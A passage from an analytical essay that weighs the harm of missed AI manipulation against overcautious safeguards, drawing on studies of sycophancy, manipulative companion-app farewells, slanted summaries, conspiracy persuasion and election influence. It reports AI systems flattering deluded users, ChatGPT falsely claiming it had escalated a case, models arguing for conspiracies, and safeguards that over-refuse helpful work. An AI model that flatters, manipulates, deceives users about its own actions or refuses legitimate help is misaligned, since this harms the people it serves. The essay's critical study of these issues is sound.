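Another difficulty with the second experiment is that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have been in the right, and for them the sycophantic assistant was giving the correct answer. The first experiment avoids this problem because the forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but its participants had no stake in the quarrel. Right after reading or chatting, participants in both experiments said what they would do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised to anyone.

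The findings about trust are more worrying for a safeguard that relies on complaints. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. They called the sycophantic assistant fair or objective about as often as they did the critical one. People who can't tell that an assistant is flattering them have no reason to complain about it or discount its advice.

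A filter that reads one reply at a time would struggle here as well, because "Your actions make sense" is good advice for one user and sycophancy for another, and the filter sees only the user's account. The problem becomes visible across many cases, when a model sides with the user in half of those where other people think the user was wrong. Developers can measure this before release with the datasets that Cheng and colleagues built for the purpose.

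### Companion apps and goodbyes

Some manipulation is much easier to see in the text. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and some of these chatbots respond to a goodbye by trying to stop the user from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, reports that 37.4% of replies to farewells on five such apps were manipulative. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot and then send a stock farewell, repeating this 200 times for each app. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

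The rate per conversation is lower, because most people leave without saying goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. If users of the five apps behave similarly, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. But more than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell, so the most engaged users would get these replies most often.

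To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
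| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user owes it an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave because it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 extra seconds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many people were simply being polite.

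The people who stayed longer don't seem to have gotten much out of it. Curiosity and anger explained why they stayed, not enjoyment or guilt. But people are unlikely to feel very guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently, and the experiment didn't test this.

Crude versions of this tactic may partly limit their own damage. In a later experiment by the same team, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. The hint about one more thing to say is harder to deal with. A friend might say the same thing when saying goodbye, and although the hint kept people longest, only about 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively.

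The technique criterion works well in this case, when it is most useful. The researchers' two coders agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative, and an app could check only the replies that follow a goodbye instead of searching every message for every kind of pressure. The incentive criterion would raise concern before launch, because the five apps make more money when users stay longer. The sixth app, which produced no manipulative farewells, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues take this to support the view that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, though one app is weak evidence. The intent criterion is the hardest to apply, since outsiders can't tell from a transcript whether a company wrote the guilt trip into its instructions or the model picked it up in training.

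### Summaries that lean

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, found that an ordinary AI summary of the 1919 Seattle General Strike can shift readers' opinions, even though nobody has an obvious commercial reason to slant it. They had 1,912 Americans read about the strike and about student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked either to write as a historian and teacher or to adopt liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

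Afterwards, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 for Wikipedia readers and 3.57 for readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries. That difference is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full point. The average for readers of the deliberately liberal summaries was 3.67, so the ordinary summaries, which GPT-4o wrote with no instruction to take a side, had about half as much effect.

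The ordinary summaries had a small effect, 0.14 standard deviations, and there is reason to doubt it. When Shu and colleagues split the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the ordinary summaries had no statistically significant effect on any group. Splitting a sample makes small effects harder to detect, but a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect within the groups. That is difficult to reconcile with an effect on the whole sample.

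The comparison is also between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended towards liberal framing when it summarised many similar events, including under simpler instructions. But that finding is about the text, and they tested readers' opinions on only two events, immediately after reading.

A filter that reads one summary at a time would miss the lean, and so would an intent test. The broad effect criterion catches it, but only through an experiment with a comparison group, and no developer could run one for every topic users ask about. Developers could more easily compare the framing of hundreds of summaries before release and look for a consistent lean.

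Even then, the only clear harm is that readers can't correct for a slant they don't know about. Someone who becomes slightly more sympathetic to strikes is not obviously worse off, and a conservative and a liberal reviewer might disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

### Detecting a problem and acting on it

One user, Allan Brooks, suffered far more serious harm. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of math that could bring down the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation took 300 hours and that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks let go of the belief.

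Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and analysed it using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and released publicly earlier that year. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). These figures come from a sample of 200 messages (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

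So OpenAI had tools that could recognise what was going wrong, but it had not said whether it ran them on live conversations. Adler ran the classifiers himself, months later. He told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which suggests that OpenAI ignored a warning, though it would have had one only if it was running the classifiers at the time. If it wasn't, it failed to look for a problem that it knew how to find. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

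What happened next is much better evidence of a failure to act, and no classifier was needed to find the case because Brooks reported it himself. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm and offered to send the transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing the name that ChatGPT called him. When he explained that they had misunderstood, he received a general message about how chatbots can make things up. He wrote a third time, with excerpts attached, and still saw no sign that anyone had read his reports.

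ChatGPT had made matters worse by assuring Brooks that it had escalated the conversation and that staff would review it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not escalate a conversation or trigger a review. Brooks was sceptical enough to contact the company himself, but a user who believed the chatbot might have waited for help that would not come.

The number of misses depends on whether we count detection or action. A false-negative rate usually treats a case as caught once a classifier flags it, but a flag doesn't help the user until a person or system acts on it. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of manipulative conversations and the company acts on one flag in ten. Then 91% of the manipulation continues. A perfect classifier would reduce that only to 90%, whereas acting on half of the existing flags would reduce it to 55%.

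OpenAI might have had a good reason not to act on these flags. Adler tested the classifiers on a conversation that had already gone badly wrong, so his results don't measure how often they would flag an ordinary one. Someone drafting a wedding speech may also get a lot of agreement and praise. Still, a high rate of agreement over hundreds of messages about a claim to have overturned mathematics is much stronger evidence than any single enthusiastic reply. The technique criterion could plausibly have caught this case within days if OpenAI had applied it to the whole conversation.

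OpenAI had known about the general problem for some time. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, reports that testers of a new voice feature in 2024 told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their sessions ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with MIT to study how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. Yet when OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode a year later, it said its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its model release process.

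### Deaths and lawsuits

Brooks recovered, but other users did not, and some of their families blame the chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. According to *Friend or Tool?*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the parents claim that ChatGPT validated his thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his death.

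Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that weeks of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him first that he was Jesus and then that the chatbot was God. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that in the logs, ChatGPT persisted even after Lines said he was worried about being delusional. 404 Media notes that people have also sued the companies behind Gemini and Character.AI.

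The complaints in the Raine and Lines suits are allegations, not court findings that ChatGPT caused anyone's injury or death. In September 2026, two months after Lines filed his suit, the public account of the case still rested on his claims and his chat logs. The logs may be good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, which is needed to judge the harm from missing manipulation. A verdict would decide liability in one case but would not show how often such cases occur.

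Causation is especially hard to judge when someone was already ill. Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, who had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Taylor came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. ChatGPT's first replies that day appeared to encourage his anger, but after its safety filters activated, it urged him to get help. His story doesn't establish whether he would have had a crisis that spring without any chatbot, or whether the chatbot turned a manageable episode into a fatal one.

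Larger collections of cases don't yet resolve this. Futurism reports that a team led by Jared Moore at Stanford studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The study can show what these conversations have in common, but it can't show how many people have similar conversations without being harmed, because everyone in it had reported harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

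### Is unintended influence the costliest miss?

Unintended manipulation may be the most harmful kind to miss. A test for intent will not catch it. Because it comes from the model's training, it can recur in any conversation where the same conditions arise, whereas a dishonest sales campaign ends when the seller stops paying for it. Users may also like it. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the assistant that flattered them, whereas a guilt-tripping AI companion annoys some people enough that they say they will leave. A company that trains on users' ratings will therefore tend to produce more flattery.

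The main objection is that the measured effects are small. Slanted summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, if they moved it at all. Participants were half a point less willing to apologise, which matters to the person owed an apology, but many people change their minds about a quarrel by the next day, and no one followed the participants for that long. The objection also holds that the dramatic cases are rare and their causes disputed.

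However, total harm can be very large even when average effects are small. Suppose, for illustration, that sycophancy does one unit of harm to every user and also sets off a crisis in one user out of 100,000, doing that person another 100,000 units of harm. The crises would then account for half of the total harm. An experiment with 800 participants would have less than a 1% chance of including anyone who would have such a crisis, and an ethics board would rightly stop the experiment if one began. The experiments therefore can't rule out rare disasters, and we can't estimate how rare they are from case reports.

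An intent test misses unintended influence such as slanted summaries and sycophancy, but the reports of serious harm are about sycophancy. Over a long conversation, it can build on a person's own mistaken beliefs, and each agreeable reply makes the next one easier to accept. A reader who gets a slightly liberal account of a strike can come across a different account the next day, but someone whose assistant keeps agreeing that he has to save the world may stop listening to anyone else.

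Whether anyone intended the influence is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. An assistant that keeps a deluded user talking harms that user whether or not the company designed it to. Sycophancy is especially harmful to miss because users reward it and can't easily recognise it, and the person it harms most may be the least likely to complain. On present evidence, sustained sycophancy towards someone who is losing touch with reality is the strongest candidate for the most harmful miss, though nobody knows how many such cases there are or how many of them the chatbot caused. A safeguard that required proof of intent would miss nearly all of them. The incentive criterion would have flagged the risk before training, and a check on whole conversations could have caught some of the cases in time to intervene.

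## What is lost when legitimate persuasion is blocked?

A safeguard that kept chatbots from changing people's minds would have blocked the help that Allan Brooks got from Gemini. The harm from such a block depends on how much good this kind of persuasion does, and the best evidence comes from experiments with people who believe conspiracy theories.

### Correcting false beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to their reasons for believing it. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

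*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern, a warning that stops short of a retraction. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results have the same direction, statistical significance and approximate size. Their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction of about 20%. Independent replication is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students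 had reproduced the results in two experiments.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested 2,193 Americans in two more studies, reported in *Just the Facts*. In the second, a conversation about the theory lowered people's confidence in it by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, while an unrelated conversation lowered it by 1.4. Of those who began above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If a safeguard blocked 1,000 such conversations with people who began above the midpoint, about 216 fewer of them would come to think their theory was probably false.

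In the first study, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The AI tries to persuade, using evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told that it is a debate | 11.9 |
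| The AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the first. The study could detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so openness about the AI's purpose may still weaken the effect by a smaller amount.

These results give a rough idea of what would be lost under each criterion. The broad effect criterion would flag successful corrections and let failed ones through. An intent test would flag the first version, in which the AI was instructed to persuade, but probably not the second, although both reduced belief by about the same amount. A developer could therefore pass the test by rewriting the instructions, and users would lose little. A technique filter would also do little damage here, because it is more likely to flag stories and appeals to empathy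 than evidence. The model relied more on stories and such appeals when it could not use evidence, and it then persuaded far fewer people.

Instead of refusing, a safeguard might replace the model's argument with neutral information. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much would be lost by doing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment with 472 participants within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 participants within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants discussed their conspiracy theory with a model, some read a list of known facts, and others had an unrelated conversation.

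Discussing the theory lowered belief by about seven points more than the unrelated conversation did. The list of facts had only about a fifth of that effect in the first experiment and an eighth in the second. But in *Just the Facts*, a single message written for the individual kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This compares different studies, but it suggests that a safeguard could shorten a corrective exchange without losing much of the benefit. Substituting a standard leaflet would lose most of it.

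How long the benefit lasts is less certain for these newer theories. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. People who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, although general belief in conspiracy theories was slightly lower.

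### Can AI spread false beliefs just as easily?

A ban on persuasion might be worth the loss of legitimate persuasion if models could persuade people of falsehoods as easily as they correct them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

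| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The ordinary model was about equally good at harmful and helpful persuasion. Telling it to be accurate removed roughly 60% of the harmful effect and kept about 85% of the helpful one, and the small loss of helpful effect could be due to chance. Banning it from changing minds would eliminate both effects.

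Suppose that raising false belief by one point does as much harm as lowering it by one point does good. A ban on persuasion would then be better than the ordinary model if conversations promoting a theory were 8% more common than conversations correcting one. It would be better than the model with the accuracy instruction only if promoting conversations were about 2.4 times as common as correcting ones. Developers who can make a model stick to accurate arguments therefore have much less reason to stop it from persuading.

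The accuracy instruction only partly solves the problem. In some conversations, the model misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker would struggle to catch. Some of the instruction's effect also came from the model not promoting the theory it was told to promote, which happened in about 15% of those conversations.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A bare refusal would probably have left people about as unsure as before.

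Banning persuasion also makes missed manipulation more harmful, because correcting a false belief is a kind of persuasion. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the promoting model had a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 19 points and ended almost six points lower than before the experiment. A safeguard that blocked the second conversation would have prolonged the harm from the first.

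The effects may also reach other people. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Among those who heard arguments against their theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory changed these intentions much less. Nobody actually posted anything, so this is only weak evidence that blocking a correction also harms people outside the conversation.

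### Coaching and therapy

Smoking is a harder test for a safeguard because the aim is to change behaviour, and smokers seldom lack facts. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested a chatbot called MIBot on 106 smokers. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor uses questions and reflections to help people find their own reasons to change, and avoids lecturing them.

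Participants' average rating of their confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 out of 10 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. Their rating of how important it was to quit rose by half a point, but the small rise in how ready they felt was not statistically significant. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because earlier research found that it predicts quitting.

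The study had no control group, which matters more than usual because the researchers mostly selected people with low confidence. People chosen for an unusually low score tend to score higher the next time, even if nothing happens in between. Participants were also paid and may have wanted to please the researchers. The study makes it plausible that blocking MIBot would leave some smokers less likely to quit, but it doesn't show how many. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* reports gains in smokers' knowledge, confidence and readiness to quit, but these are also before-and-after comparisons.

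A pilot trial of another chatbot, QuitBot, measured whether people had stopped smoking. Among those who viewed all 42 days of its short conversations, 63% reported three months later that they had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% for a text-message programme. People who finish a long programme may be unusually determined to quit, so the difference probably overstates the chatbot's effect. The protocol for the full trial, Fred Hutch's *Full Scale Randomized Trial of an Innovative Conversational Agent for Smoking Cessation*, describes a comparison of the same two programmes with 823 people in each group, which should give a much better estimate.

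In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The trial shows that using Therabot was better than waiting, but it didn't compare Therabot with other treatments. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages, a safeguard that ordinary chatbots lack.

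The broad effect criterion would block all of these programmes when they worked. The technique criterion would block them less predictably. Motivational interviewing includes praising people for their achievements, which a flattery detector might flag. It also steers people towards a goal without arguing for it directly, which could look covert to a reviewer who didn't know the user had signed up for help with quitting.

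Fear and urgency are more likely to cause a wrong block. Someone who describes crushing chest pain should be told that they may be having a heart attack and need an ambulance immediately. A classifier that looks only at the reply will detect fear, time pressure and an instruction to act without thinking. A reply to a smoker who has asked for blunt warnings about lung cancer poses a milder version of the same problem. To classify either reply correctly, the safeguard has to check whether the danger is real and what the user asked for.

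MIBot's safeguard shows that a high false-positive rate need not do much harm. A second model checked each reply for anything that might encourage self-harm, including smoking, and Ali and colleagues deliberately made it oversensitive. When it flagged a reply, the system wrote another and checked again. The system always produced an acceptable reply within four attempts, so users lost a particular wording but could continue the conversation. However, the researchers did not measure whether the replacements were less persuasive than the originals.

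### OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT

OpenAI's safeguards had a more noticeable effect on users. In September 2025, the company began switching some ChatGPT conversations to a more cautious model when they became emotional or sensitive. Users complained that OpenAI was replacing the model they had chosen without clearly telling them. The following month, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems, and said OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases.

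Altman gave no figures, but OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or about one in 1,400, show signs of possible psychosis or mania. This suggests why so many of the people affected would have been at little risk. Even if ten times as many needed protection, restricting everyone would cover more than 140 other people for each one who needed it. Most of them would never notice, because they use ChatGPT for code or recipes, but those who talk to it about grief, loneliness or a difficult marriage would lose out.

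Altman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI thought it had restricted too much, but it doesn't show that the restrictions did more harm than good. The company also had a commercial reason to relax them. And complaints are a poor measure of lost benefit, because some may have come from people the restrictions were protecting, who had grown dependent on the earlier model.

A company could learn more by testing its safeguard on conversations known to be helpful. Ali and colleagues have released the transcripts of their 106 counselling sessions. Counting how many of these sessions the safeguard would interrupt would give a false-positive rate for real attempts at persuasion.

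### How blocking persuasion can produce flattery

A ban on changing minds can also create the kind of influence it is meant to prevent. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might teach the models to keep people from changing their minds, even people who want to.

Suppose a developer trains a model with this reward:

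Reward = accuracy − λ × change in the user's belief

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each point of change in the user's belief, in either direction. Suppose an accurate correction earns one unit for accuracy and lowers a false belief by 15 points, while agreeing with the user earns nothing for accuracy and raises the belief by one point. Agreement gets the higher reward when λ is more than 1/14 of a unit, because the penalty for the correction's 14 extra points of change is then larger than the one unit it earns for accuracy.

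However, the model can do better than either of these by correcting the user so feebly that nothing changes, which earns the unit for accuracy and avoids the penalty. The penalty alone would therefore tend to produce vague, unconvincing corrections. Flattery becomes likely when the developer also rewards users' approval, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings, because even a feeble correction can annoy people, while agreement seldom does.

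A penalty on changing people in either direction would also discourage flattery, which Cheng and colleagues found changes people too. But the penalty is potentially much larger for correcting a firmly held false belief than for confirming it. In *Just the Facts*, believers began at about 81 points out of 100, so agreement could raise their belief by at most 19 points, while a correction could lower it by as much as 81.

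A developer could test this prediction by training two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing how often each corrects false claims and how many people it convinces. Until someone does this, the argument is a good reason not to penalise all belief change, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy such a penalty would cause.

Refusals can influence people as well. A parent who asks about a vaccine's side effects and gets no answer may conclude that the truth is alarming. Moralising can also backfire, because pressure can make an undecided person more reluctant to change. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing avoid giving orders for this reason, and Ali and colleagues note that pushing people to plan too early can drive them away from quitting. Replacing patient coaching with a stern reminder that smoking is harmful may therefore be worse than saying nothing.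 Srivastav and colleagues rightly count excessive caution as a covert influence, at least when users can't see that a safeguard has shaped the reply.

### Can blocked users turn elsewhere?

Supporters of strict safeguards can reply that a person who doesn't get help from one chatbot can ask another, call a helpline or talk to a doctor. If so, when a safeguard blocks persuasion, the person loses little more than the time it takes to look elsewhere.

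This is a good reply when users know that the safeguard has blocked something, want what it blocked, and can get something similar soon enough. A smoker who has already decided to quit probably loses very little from a clear refusal that includes a helpline number. Human help may work as well in principle. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that an AI's arguments still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the benefit doesn't depend on people's respect for machines.

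But few people can supply the same arguments. Costello and colleagues point out in *Just the Facts* that even a well-informed person knows only a small part of the evidence about the theories a believer might bring up. For example, a friend who knows a lot about vaccines may have nothing useful to say about the moon landing.

Many of those who would benefit most are also not looking for help. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of smokers are ambivalent about quitting. An ambivalent smoker might mention smoking while asking about a cough and respond well to a few good questions, but is unlikely to seek a counsellor after the assistant drops the subject. People who believe conspiracy theories have even less reason to look for someone to prove them wrong.

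In the earlier example of an assistant that refuses to help someone quit smoking, nine in ten users noticed the refusal and recovered 90% of what they had lost, which left 19% of the harm. If only three in ten of those who notice look for help elsewhere, and they still recover 90%, about 76% of the harm remains. That is four times as much lasting harm, even though just as many users notice the refusal.

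People's reluctance to seek correction also limits the harm a safeguard can do by blocking it. The researchers paid their participants, and New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the main difficulty is getting people to engage willingly. If hardly any believers would use a debunking chatbot, blocking it would do little harm. But people already use general-purpose assistants, and a false belief may come up while they are asking about something else. Blocking corrections there would deprive them of a correction they would not have sought out.

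If only one chatbot treats all belief change as manipulation, people can use another. They lose that option if every company adopts the same restriction, whether because of a law or an industry-wide standard. Even when other chatbots are available, they may not help in an emergency, since someone with chest pain may not have time to find a less cautious one.

### Why these losses rarely appear in incident reports

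Suppose a coaching chatbot would increase the share of smokers who quit by five percentage points. If a safeguard blocks it for 1,000 smokers, 50 people who would have quit keep smoking. Nobody can identify them, because most of the 1,000 would have kept smoking anyway and some would have quit without the chatbot. If a doctor diagnoses one of the 50 with lung cancer years later, the patient's smoking will be in the medical record, but the assistant's refusal to discuss it won't be.

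When a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, by contrast, there is a transcript, a victim and often a family that wants an explanation. Journalists can report the case and lawyers can take it to court. A company that learns only from such cases will keep tightening its safeguards, because nearly all its evidence is of missed manipulation. Complaints about refusals partly balance this, but they come from people who wanted the help, not from the undecided smoker who never knew it was available.

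Even a small number of serious losses can change which safeguard is worth using. Suppose that wrongly blocking an ordinary reply does one unit of harm and wrongly blocking effective coaching does 100. If 2% of wrong flags fall on coaching, the average wrong flag does about three units of harm. In the earlier example, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 23.5 replies for each case of manipulation it caught. A missed manipulation would then have to be about 70 times as bad as wrongly blocking an ordinary reply for the judge to be worth using. If coaching made up 10% of the wrong flags, it would have to be about 256 times as bad. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, a company would have to withhold the safeguard from a random group of consenting users and compare how many people quit with and without it.

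## Do wider deployment and more capable models change which error is worse?

When OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By December 2026 the figure was more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Both the same update and a rule that stopped ChatGPT from correcting false beliefs would now reach 2.4 times as many people.

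More users therefore don't automatically make one error worse relative to the other. With ten times as many replies to screen, GPT-4.1 would make ten times as many errors of each kind, and its break-even cost ratio would still be 23.5. But a company with more users should spend more on reducing both errors, because improving a detector costs roughly the same whether it serves a million people or a billion.

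This reasoning assumes that each error does the same harm however many others occur. The assumption fails if the harm depends on a collective result such as an election, especially when the errors all push people the same way. It can also fail if harm builds up before anyone notices.

### A close election

Suppose a million people vote and candidate A is on course to beat candidate B by 5,000 votes, or 0.5 percentage points. Of these voters, 400,000 (40%) consult the same assistant, and it leads 1% of them to switch from A to B. Each of the 4,000 switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap changes by 8,000 votes, or 0.8 points, and B wins by 3,000.

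The general formula is:

Change in margin = 2 × share of voters who use the assistant × share of users who switch × net direction

Net direction is 1 if every switch favours B, −1 if every switch favours A, and 0 if the switches split evenly. If each of the 4,000 people were equally likely to switch in either direction, the gap would typically change by only about 126 votes. B wins only if more than about 81% of the switches favour B.

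The same number of errors can decide an election or barely affect it. A formula that adds up harm one reply at a time can't represent this, because A still wins after 2,499 voters switch to B, but B wins after 2,501 do.

The assumption that 40% of voters consult an assistant matches the highest available estimate. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and a Pew Research Center survey found that 8% of adults had used AI for election information. If 8% of voters consulted an assistant, a 1% switching rate among them would move the margin by 0.16 points, and more than 3% would have to switch to reverse the result.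 These surveys also cover every AI tool, while the example requires voters to use one assistant, or several with the same lean.

### Which way do the errors point?

Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton researchers tested whether ChatGPT's answers favoured either party (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In five states with close Senate races, 160 people installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and with it off. Two AI judges then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

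Switching memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by a little under a tenth of a point. This pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so the effects on the election result should mostly cancel if the two groups use ChatGPT about equally. The lean shared by all users was much larger, averaging about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side on a set of news questions both before and after the vote, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026).

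A shared lean in the ratings is not necessarily an error, because an accurate answer about bad news for one party may look slanted, and the judges were language models. The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and they did not test whether the answers changed anyone's vote. But if ChatGPT does influence how people vote, a shared lean could change an election result.

Explicit candidate recommendations are probably less worrying than they first appear, because matching candidates to a voter's own priorities can be legitimate help and sends different voters to different candidates. In a Yale study of about 2,500 chatbot users, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of conversations in which users asked for a recommendation after sharing their political views, and Claude did so in 40%. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their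 answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when its reporters posed as a liberal and a conservative, four of five chatbots eventually gave both of them lists of suitable candidates. Such matching becomes dangerous when its errors consistently lean in the same direction.

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases the chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, regardless of what the user asked. Because the two parties are opponents, a simple left-right measure might show little overall slant. But some other parties were practically invisible even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, the University of Amsterdam (2025) notes. Those parties lose votes to both sides, so errors in opposite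 directions don't cancel out for them. The regulator emphasised that nobody had deliberately biased the chatbots, according to The Jakarta Post (2025), so a test for intent would not have flagged them.

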